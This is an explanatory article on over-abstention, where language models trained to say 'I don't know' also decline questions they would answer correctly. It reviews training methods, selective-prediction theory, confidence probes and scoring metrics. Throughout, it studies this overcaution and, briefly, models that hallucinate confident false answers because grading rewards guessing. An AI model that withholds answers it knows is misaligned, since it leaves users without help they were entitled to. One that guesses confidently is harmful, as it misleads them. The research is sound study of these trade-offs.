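# Over-abstention and lost helpfulness after honesty fine-tuning

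## What over-abstention is and how models are trained to say "I don't know"

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to answer fluently whether or not they have learned the relevant facts. Developers can counter this with honesty fine-tuning, further training meant to make a model say "I don't know" when it does not know. This training reduces false answers, but it also makes models decline some questions they would have answered correctly. Researchers call this side effect over-abstention, over-refusal or over-conservativeness.

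*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about a common drug. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of a small model (Qwen3-4B) on the same 3,468 prompts. They trained the first on example responses as human contributors had written them. For the second, they removed every claim that the untuned model could not recall consistently, and replaced the response with a refusal where too little remained. Both versions were then asked to write a paragraph on what they knew about Lovenox. The first explained that it is a brand of enoxaparin, which prevents and treats blood clots, and a fact-checking pipeline found support for all 21 of its claims. The second replied, "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

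The same reply was correct when the prompt asked for a biography of Maja Jager, a Danish archer. The ordinary version made up a biography of a Swedish singer, while the other version declined in exactly the words it had used for Lovenox. A user can't tell from the wording which of the two refusals replaced a good answer.

### Abstention and safety refusal

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or confidence. In a safety refusal, the model declines because the answer could do harm or break a rule, even if the model knows it. Some researchers use "abstention" for both. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals on ethical grounds, and treats an expression of doubt as a partial abstention. The narrower sense is the useful one for honesty fine-tuning, because when a model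 over-abstains, the user loses a correct and harmless answer.

Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals can look alike, and they also overlap inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 matched sets of prompts. For example, a request for a phone number is a knowledge problem if its target is fictional and a safety problem if its target is real and sensitive. Each of these prompts had a close twin that the model should answer. The researchers measured how a model's internal activations shifted between the answerable twin and the prompt it declined. At the layer of closest agreement, the shifts for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models (1 would mean an identical direction). A classifier trained to detect safety refusals from the activations also detected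 knowledge-based ones with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge-based refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above chance.

Son and colleagues found that training models for safety refusal first and abstention afterwards substantially reduced general capability and correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both. The amount of over-abstention after honesty fine-tuning may therefore depend partly on what other refusal training a model has had.

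### Four outcomes, one of them hidden

A factual question with a correct answer has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the model answers and whether its answer is, or would have been, right.

| | Answer right, or would have been | Answer wrong, or would have been |
|---|---|---|
| **Model answers** | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| **Model abstains** | Over-abstention | Warranted abstention |

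*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) labels the same four boxes as combinations of "known" and "unknown". Over-abstentions are its "unknown knowns", things the model does not know that it knows. Researchers cannot inspect a model's knowledge directly, so *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) approximates it by whether the model answers correctly, and most later work does the same.

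*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a looser definition, counting every refusal of a question that has an answer as over-abstention, even if the model would have got it wrong. The two definitions can give very different rates. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions that had a valid option. That figure is an upper limit on over-abstention in the strict sense, because some of those abstentions presumably replaced wrong answers.

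To separate over-abstentions from warranted ones, researchers need to know what the model would have answered. An ordinary test run records only "I don't know", which a grader can't mark right or wrong. Researchers address this in three ways.

One way to measure over-abstention is to compare a model's responses before and after training. Yang and colleagues sort each question by whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or said "I don't know" at each stage. They count a question that moves from correct to "I don't know" as over-conservative. But fine-tuning also changes what a model can answer, so the earlier responses are an imperfect guide to what the trained model would have said if it hadn't abstained.

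A more direct check is to make the tuned model answer the questions it declined. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, first letting the model decline questions, then giving it only the declined ones with instructions that require an answer. Some correct forced answers are lucky guesses, though. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) covers an experiment on questions where a random guess is right half the time. When the "Unknown" option was removed, models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined. If they could either answer a question reliably or only guess at random, they could reliably answer about a third of them (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66). The models' own explanations did not reveal this, because they attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the question being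 unanswerable.

The remaining option is to give the declined questions to a sibling model that was not trained to abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), one model lost as much for a wrong answer as it gained for a right one, while its sibling faced no penalty for errors. On the mathematics problems in MATH, the sibling solved a third of those that the penalised model had declined. Answering all of them would therefore have produced roughly two errors for every success, a net loss at that penalty. Abstaining can be sensible for a group of questions and still include many over-abstentions, because the model cannot tell which of its doubtful answers are right.

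### Coverage and three kinds of accuracy

Four measures recur in the literature and are often confused. *Coverage* is the share of all questions that the model attempts. *Overall accuracy* is the share of all questions, including those it declines, that the model answers correctly. *Attempted accuracy* is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. *Forced accuracy* is overall accuracy when the model must answer every question.

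Suppose a model attempts all 100 questions in a set before honesty fine-tuning and gets 60 right. Suppose also that the training changes only its willingness to answer, not its knowledge.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 48 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 12 |
| Warranted abstentions | 0 | 28 |
| Over-abstentions | 0 | 12 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 48% |
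| Attempted accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Forced accuracy | 60% | 60% |

Attempted accuracy rises by 20 points while overall accuracy falls by 12, because the model gives 28 fewer wrong answers and 12 fewer right ones. Both accuracy figures are correct, but reporting only one can make the training look like a plain success or a plain failure.

Overall accuracy equals coverage times attempted accuracy (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48), so any two of these numbers give the third. Forced accuracy minus overall accuracy gives the over-abstentions as a share of all questions, here 12 percentage points. The forced run is needed to calculate how many of the 40 abstentions were over-abstentions.

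The over-abstention rate also depends on which denominator an author uses. The 12 lost answers are 12% of all questions, 20% of the questions the model could answer, and 30% of its abstentions.

At the same coverage, a model that declined 40 questions at random would keep about 36 correct answers, and its attempted accuracy would stay near 60%. A model that predicted its own errors perfectly would decline exactly the 40 questions it would get wrong and keep all 60 correct answers. The invented model keeps 48, halfway between the two. Many studies combine such results into a single composite score, which has its own problems.

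### The basic training recipe

Most honesty fine-tuning starts from a set of questions with known answers and builds training data to fit one particular model. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, describe the common procedure, which comes to four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in the training set.
2. Grade its responses against the reference answers.
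3. Keep an answer as the training target where the model succeeded, and substitute "I don't know" where it failed.
4. Fine-tune the model on the combined data.

The training data have to be specific to each model because the refusals should match the gaps in that model's knowledge. A large model may be able to answer a question that a small one can't.

The results of the second step depend heavily on what counts as success. A single attempt takes little compute but is noisy, since a model that samples its words at random may get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues therefore draw ten responses to each question and set a labelling threshold, the share that must be correct for the question to count as known. Cheng and colleagues set it at 1.0 in their main experiments, so even a question that the model answers correctly nine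 times out of ten gets a refusal as its target, and the model is trained to decline something it usually gets right. Grading also adds some error, because Cheng and colleagues check whether the reference answer appears in the response, which agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on the trivia questions they use.

### R-Tuning

R-Tuning, short for refusal-aware instruction tuning, is an early and influential version of the recipe. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to guess because every training question comes with a confident answer, including questions about facts the model never learned. They had each model answer every training question once, then sorted the questions by whether the model's answer matched the reference answer.

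The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer for every question, asks whether the model is sure, and appends "I am sure" to the questions the model got right and "I am unsure" to the others. The tuned model therefore still gives the user an answer when it is unsure. A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answer with one of 16 stock expressions of uncertainty. Later papers often use the name R-Tuning for something close to this variant. For example, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as assigning "I don't know" to the questions a model cannot answer.

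Some of the 16 stock phrases mean that the answer can't be known, not just that the model doesn't know it. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, R-Tuning-R replied that it was impossible to know, which is false, since he died in Paris. The abstention did avoid the error made by a conventionally tuned model, which answered Lyon.

Zhang and colleagues measured attempted accuracy, the share of willingly answered questions that the model got right. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 85.95% after R-Tuning-R, against 63.72% after conventional fine-tuning. However, the R-Tuning-R model answered only 44.11% of the questions. Multiplying its two figures gives an overall accuracy of about 38%, far below that of the conventional model, which attempted every question. Not all of that gap is over-abstention, because the conventional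 model also had more correct answers to learn from.

The untuned model is a better comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that it correctly answered 37.79% of all the questions and 72.23% of those that R-Tuning-R attempted. It follows that the tuned model declined roughly one in six of the questions the untuned model got right, or about 6% of all questions.

### Three ways to train

Training usually ends with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make one target response to each question more probable. Both versions of R-Tuning work this way.

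Preference optimisation gives the model two responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Cheng and colleagues, for example, label a correct answer as preferred over "I don't know" when the model knows the answer, and "I don't know" as preferred over a wrong answer when it does not, so the training data explicitly mark needless abstention as a mistake.

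Reinforcement learning scores each of the model's own responses with a reward and makes high-scoring responses more frequent. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) have a model answer each question ten times and mark each answer "sure" or "unsure", treating "unsure" as abstention. They reward the model for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten answers share its meaning, and "unsure" if fewer do.

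## Why avoiding errors costs correct answers in theory

Whether a model should answer a question or abstain depends on how likely it is to be right and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

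| Penalty L | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer with a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 |

A model that follows this rule perfectly will still over-abstain. If it has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, then at L = 3 answering them all would earn 70 points and lose 90, so it should decline every one, including the 70 it would have got right. At L = 9, it should decline even questions it would get right 89% of the time.

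### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading sets L to zero. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The threshold is then zero, and a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining. Since at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct, abstaining never maximizes the expected score. The researchers found right-or-wrong grading in nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

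A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. When told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right. Abstaining had therefore reduced its correct answers by about 6 percentage points, roughly a quarter of those it could give, and its wrong answers by about 56 points.

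Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce errors. They had each of four leading models answer every SimpleQA question twice, and replaced the answer with an abstention if the model labeled its two answers inconsistent. They report accuracy and a net score (correct minus wrong), and subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
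|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With the check, all four models score lower on accuracy but higher when wrong answers lose a point. A developer who wants to top an accuracy leaderboard would therefore leave the check out. But the researchers did not train any model under either scoring rule, so the experiment supports their point about incentives more directly than the further claim that models guess because of grading.

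Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust its threshold. They also point out that a penalty of L for errors creates the same incentive as partial credit of L/(1 + L) for abstaining: 75% credit for "I don't know" is equivalent to a penalty of 3. (The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, which appears to be a slip.)

Changing the penalty doesn't give a model information about its chance of answering correctly. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a rescaled version of the same rule and note that it gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its probability of success. How many correct answers a model loses depends on how accurate those estimates are.

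### The curve of error against coverage

The theory of selective prediction addresses this problem and is much older than language models. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces it to Chow's 1957 work. A selective predictor combines a model that produces answers with a confidence score for each answer. It releases an answer if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Lowering the threshold step by step raises coverage, and plotting the error rate among attempted answers at each step gives a curve. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) explains that the quality of this curve depends on how well the score ranks answers by their likelihood of being correct.

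For a model with a forced accuracy of 60%, a perfect ranking gives no errors up to 60% coverage. Beyond that point, only wrong answers remain, so the error rate rises to 25% at 80% coverage and 40% at full coverage. With a random ranking, the error rate stays near 40% throughout.

Real scores fall between these limits. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall from a perfect ranking to inherently unpredictable questions, a model too weak for the task, answers ranked in the wrong order, small samples, and imperfect training or a change in the data. Wrong ordering leads directly to over-abstention, because any threshold strict enough to exclude an error also excludes the correct answers ranked below it.

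### Calibration does not imply discrimination

Researchers have often reported that language models are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Calibration alone isn't enough for the answering rule. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. It should therefore answer everything at L = 1 and nothing at L = 3.

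A second model also gets 60 questions out of 100 right. Its confidence is 95% on 60 of the questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 7.5% on the other 40, of which it gets 3 right. This model is just as well calibrated, but at L = 3 it can abstain on the 40 low-confidence questions and lose only 3 correct answers.

The two models differ in discrimination, which researchers usually measure by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the model that always reports 60% and about 0.94 for the other.

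Better calibration rarely fixes poor discrimination. Common methods such as temperature scaling stretch or compress the scores but leave them in much the same order, and Rabanser and Papernot found that such methods do little to close the gap to a perfect ranking. Calibration still matters for choosing the right point on the curve, because a model with inflated confidence will answer questions that it should decline at the chosen penalty.

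### A simulation of the loss

Yona and colleagues estimated how many correct answers are lost when confidence scores only partly separate right answers from wrong ones. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the scores of correct answers from a distribution that leans high, Beta(1.8, 1.0), and those of wrong answers from one that leans low, Beta(1.0, 1.3). The two overlap heavily and give an AUROC of 0.71. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that any loss would come from the overlap and not from misstated probabilities. Then they raised the confidence threshold and counted the right and wrong answers that remained.

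Cutting wrong answers from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct ones. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC was 0.95 or higher.

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 1,000 questions, the model with an AUROC of 0.71 would give about 360 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers would be wrong. To reduce the error rate among its answers to 5% with the same two distributions, the model would have to give up about 97% of its correct answers.

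Yona and colleagues cite published AUROC values for factual questions, most between 0.70 and 0.85, to show that 0.71 is realistic. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) reported an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, using a score based on how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Savage and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and Kang and colleagues (2025) found 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. These are only three papers, and none covers the models of 2026.

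The loss also depends on the shape of the overlap, which AUROC does not capture. Suppose 42% of a model's correct answers scored higher than every error, and the rest had the same spread of scores as the errors. The AUROC would again be 0.71, but the model would lose 46% of its correct answers to reach the 5% target, and 58% to avoid errors altogether. If instead 42% of the errors scored lower than every correct answer, and the rest had the same spread of scores as the correct answers, the model would lose 66% to reach the same target. The 52% therefore illustrates the likely scale of the loss, which can be higher or lower at the same AUROC. Yona and colleagues advise researchers to publish the whole curve because a single AUROC figure does not show these differences.

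### Is the loss unavoidable?

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models "may fundamentally lack the discriminative power to perfectly separate truths from errors", in which case a model could not avoid every error without also withholding some correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, rejects the claim that hallucinations (confident false statements) are inevitable, because models can abstain. The two positions are compatible, since a model that abstains to avoid errors can still lose correct answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would decline most of what people ask. The open question is how many correct answers a model must give up to avoid errors.

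Yona and colleagues support the conjecture with results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the more accurate ones abstained heavily, and no model combined high accuracy with few errors. That pattern fits poor discrimination, but it could also arise if developers had never trained for anything better. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They trained models to confess their own misbehaviour, and the models learned to admit deliberate violations, but the training didn't carry over to factual errors.

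The main objection is that a model's internal activations may hold a better signal of truth than its expressed confidence, and that researchers could extract this signal with better probes (small classifiers trained on those activations). There is good evidence that models don't use all the information they hold. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reviews studies that found internal signs of correctness or unanswerability in models that answered anyway. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates and separately tested the facts that decided the choice. For one Claude configuration, 61% of the wrong choices were on questions where the model got both deciding facts right when tested on them separately, so those errors were not due to missing knowledge. But a model that could have worked out the right answer may still lack an internal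 signal that the answer it gave is wrong.

Direct tests of probes give the objection partial support. On science questions, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.693 from the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.578 from the probability the model gave its answer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to stop probes from relying on superficial cues such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct, and balanced the examples so that the answer alone gave no clue.

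These probes, trained on one set of trivia questions, beat conventional ones in five of six tests on unfamiliar datasets. In one case, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65. This supports the objection that a better probe can extract more information. But their AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.76 on the familiar dataset and 0.57 to 0.74 on the others, well below the 0.95 at which the simulated loss becomes small.

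Some probes achieve perfect scores, but on easier tasks. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that a model's activations separated invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Recognising an invented name is much easier than judging whether an answer about a real person is right. Strengthening the signal inside the model also barely changed its behaviour. *TRAPSBench* (2026) found that probes could perfectly separate answerable from unanswerable inputs in models that handle both images and text, but only when trained and tested on the same dataset. Across datasets, the median AUROC was 0.73 to 0.82.

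On this evidence, current methods lose many correct answers, but nobody has shown that all of the loss is unavoidable. The conjecture is unproven, and most of these probing experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger models may separate right answers from wrong ones better. Some loss would probably remain however much probes improved. If a model has narrowed a date down to two years and picks one at random, nothing in its activations can reveal whether the pick was correct. Yona and colleagues would have the model hedge such an answer instead of withholding it.

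### A stricter threshold or a better curve

A developer can reduce errors by making the model's threshold for answering stricter, but this moves the model along its existing curve of correct answers against errors, so it also gives fewer correct answers. A developer can instead improve the curve, so that the model gives more correct answers for the same number of errors, through better discrimination or by teaching the model more facts. Yona and colleagues believe that teaching models more facts accounts for most past progress. Both a stricter threshold and a better curve can lower the error rate, so they ask researchers to compare methods at the same error rate.

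Terven and colleagues report a result that comes close to meeting this standard. For their baseline, they asked Qwen3-14B whether its own answer was true, calibrated the resulting score and released answers that scored above a threshold. They then trained a separate selector on 8,000 graded answers to predict which were correct. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Correct answers therefore rose from about 16% to 26% of all questions while wrong ones stayed at about 4.5%, which a change of threshold alone would not be expected to achieve.

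The selector also beat the baseline on NQ-Open, a second set of questions, but it scored worse than a system that abstains on every question. That can happen only if the answers it gave were right less often than the threshold requires, so the calibration learned on TriviaQA had not carried over.

The simulation by Yona and colleagues changes only the threshold and keeps the answers and their scores fixed. Honesty fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the loss of correct answers may be smaller or larger than simulated. In the reward experiments of *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained with no penalty for wrong answers got about 88.6% of the MATH problems right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25% and correct ones to 87.6%, so the model avoided 45% of its errors and lost about 1% of its correct answers. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75% and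 correct ones to about 63%, a reduction of 76% in errors and about 29% in correct answers. With the simulated scores at an AUROC of 0.71, the same reductions in errors would remove about 17% and 48% of the correct answers. One possible reason for the smaller loss in the experiments is that a model can check a calculation in a way that it can't check a remembered date.

Fine-tuning can also do worse than the model's confidence curve suggests. A fine-tuned model learns when to say "I don't know" from its training data instead of applying an explicit threshold. Yona and colleagues warn that models may learn to express doubt whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of their own uncertainty. Such a model would decline questions about obscure people even when it was confident of the right answer.

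## How studies score the balance, and where the scores mislead

Honesty fine-tuning usually removes right answers along with wrong ones. A study that ranks models by a single score therefore has to set how many lost correct answers count as much as one avoided error. Few studies state this ratio, but readers can work it out from each score's formula. It corresponds to the penalty L for a wrong answer.

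Before training, the invented model from earlier gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After training, it gets 48 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 40. The change looks very different under six common scores.

| Score | Before training | After training | If it declined everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Truthful rate | 60 | 76 | 40 |
| F-score | 60 | 60 | 0 |
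| Omniscience Index | 20 | 36 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 0 | 30 | 0 |

### Scores that depend on the untrained model

Yang and colleagues compare each response after training with the response to the same question before it, and calculate three scores:

- The *over-conservativeness score* is the share of previously correct questions that the model now declines. For the invented model it is 12/60, or 20%.
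- The *prudence score* covers the questions that the model did not answer correctly either before or after training, and is the share of them that it now declines. Here it is 28/40, or 70%.
- The *honesty score* is the average of prudence and 100% minus over-conservativeness, here (70 + 80)/2 = 75.

A model that answers every question and a model that declines every question both get an honesty score of 50. Between these extremes, the weight of an error depends on the model's original accuracy. Over-conservativeness is a share of the questions the model originally got right, and prudence is roughly a share of those it got wrong, so each question in the smaller group counts for more. For the invented model, one avoided error offsets 60/40 = 1.5 lost correct answers. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Yang and colleagues tested on TriviaQA, which started at 73.7% accuracy, one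 avoided error offsets about 2.8.

A model can therefore score high on honesty while losing a noticeable number of correct answers. In that test, the training method with the best honesty score (75.9) left the model with 68.9% accuracy, while another method scored 74.1 on honesty and kept accuracy at 73.3%. These accuracy figures also count responses that express doubt but contain the right answer.

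The honesty score leaves out changes in what the model can answer. If a right answer becomes wrong after training, the over-conservativeness score treats it like an answer that stayed right. Newly correct answers are left out of both component scores. Yang and colleagues designed the score this way to separate excessive caution from forgetting, and they therefore report accuracy alongside it.

The *truthful rate* of Cheng and colleagues is the share of all questions that the model either answers correctly or declines with good reason. Wrong answers and over-abstentions count equally as failures, so preventing one wrong answer at the loss of one correct answer leaves the rate unchanged. But the rate depends on which questions the researchers label as unknown. Their main threshold labels a question as known only if the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten, so declining a question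 that the model got right nine times before fine-tuning counts as truthful.

Because the label is so strict, a model can score well by declining every question. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google, 75.35% of the questions were labelled unknown, so a model that declined them all would have a truthful rate of that same percentage. The best trained model reached 72.30%, even though it answered 15.4% of the questions correctly. On TriviaQA, where fewer questions were labelled unknown, declining everything would score only 54.95%, well below every trained model.

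### The F-score of SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA and an F-score that can be computed without an earlier version of the model. The F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and attempted accuracy, an average that lies closer to the lower of the two. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n abstentions, it equals 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

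"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" points out a loophole in SimpleQA's F-score: a model can always raise its expected score by guessing when it has at least a 50% chance of being right. Guessing can raise the score even when the chance is well below 50%. The F-score is twice the number of correct answers, divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. Attempting one more question therefore adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. A guess raises the expected score whenever its probability of being right is greater than F/2, where F is the model's current score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right.

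This makes the penalty L for each error F/(2 − F), or about 0.24 correct answers for GPT-4o. The penalty reaches 1 only for a perfect model, so the models that make the most errors are penalized least for each one.

The F-score can rank a model higher even when it gives many more wrong answers. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 38.4 against 35.0, but Claude gave 24.7 percentage points fewer wrong answers and only 9.3 fewer right ones. Claude would rank higher under a score that adds one point for each right answer and subtracts more than about 0.38 points for each wrong one.

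Developers still use the F-score. *Thomson* (2026), a model report, uses it for SimpleQA Verified on the grounds that it makes abstention "neither free nor fatal". In *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI reports its own run of the same test, but gives the share of correct answers instead because it is easier to interpret.

In August 2026 Epoch AI also began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The old accuracy figures therefore reflected both knowledge and willingness to answer. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new accuracy figures are close to forced accuracy, so they measure knowledge better, but on their own they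 can't show whether a model abstains too often.

### The Omniscience Index and the hallucination rate

Wei and colleagues also suggested a score that avoids the loophole by subtracting a fixed penalty L for each wrong answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) adopted this idea for a test of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They cite Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary grading encourages guessing. They set the penalty at 1, so their Omniscience Index is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong answers, per 100 questions. Partly correct answers, such as "25" where the answer is 24.8, count as zero.

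The penalty for a wrong answer is at least explicit here, but it is the same for every question, whether an error would be harmless or dangerous. On this hard test, a model that declined every question would again do surprisingly well, since its score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at the launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. The top score has since risen from 4.8 to 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, so a model that declined everything would now be far behind the leader.

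The same test produces a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. At the launch, GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of all its responses were wrong (0.81 × 61%).

Over-abstention lowers the hallucination rate. The invented model has 12 wrong answers among 52 questions not answered correctly, a rate of 23%. If it also declined 20 of the questions it now gets right, the rate would fall to 12/72, or 17%, with the same number of errors. If it instead learned the answers to 20 of the questions it now declines, the rate would rise to 12/32, or 38%. Optimising this rate alone would therefore favour a model that withholds correct answers over one that knows more. In Artificial Analysis'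 results, a model with only about a billion parameters has the lowest rate, 1%.

### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues wanted a single score that covers both errors and lost answers and needs no labels for individual questions. They plot each model's share of correct answers on the horizontal axis and its share of wrong answers on the vertical axis. The points for the untrained and trained models form a triangle with the origin. The score is based on its area divided by the area a perfect model would give.

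Write c₁ and w₁ for the correct and wrong rates before training, and c₂ and w₂ for the rates afterwards. A perfect model has the rates 1 and 0. Twice the area of the triangle, counted as negative if the trained model lies above the untrained model's line, is c₂w₁ − w₂c₁. For the perfect model the same expression is just w₁. Dividing one by the other gives

THS = c₂ − w₂ × (c₁/w₁).

The score is the correct rate after fine-tuning minus a penalty for errors, which is the wrong rate after fine-tuning multiplied by the ratio of right to wrong answers before fine-tuning.

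Zhu and colleagues applied the score to Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Before training, the model got 66.8% right and 33.1% wrong, so each error cancels 66.8/33.1, or about 2.02, correct answers. After the basic recipe, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed, it got 63.9% right and 21.6% wrong, for a score of 63.9 − 21.6 × 2.02, or about 20. Their own method, CRaFT, selects the training examples more carefully and raised the score to 34, with even fewer correct answers. The other scores can be calculated from the same results.

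| Llama 3 8B on MMLU | Correct | Wrong | THS | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0 | 66.8 | 33.7 |
| Basic recipe | 63.9% | 21.6% | 20.4 | 68.9 | 42.3 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 34.0 | 65.4 | 43.7 |

CRaFT is far ahead on the Truthful Helpfulness Score, but it leads the basic recipe by little more than a point when wrong answers are simply subtracted from correct ones. It has the lowest F-score, and the untrained model has the highest overall accuracy.

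Weighting errors by the model's ratio of right to wrong answers before training gives random abstention a score of zero, because declining questions at random removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. The score is therefore positive only if training did better than random abstention. It can reveal a failure that a drop in errors would hide. On Natural Questions, the basic recipe cut Llama 3 8B's wrong answers from 59.7% to 25.6%, but its correct answers also fell, from 40.3% to 17.2%. Both fell by about 57%, and the score was −0.1.

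However, the penalty is an odd measure of how much errors matter. For the same model, one error cancels out about 4.1 correct answers on a set of school science questions, 2.0 on MMLU and 0.68 on Natural Questions. These differences arise only because the untrained model was more accurate on some tests than others, not because wrong answers do more harm on those tests. Scores from different tests, or from different starting models, therefore can't be compared as measures of usefulness.

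### Where older scores rank a worse model higher

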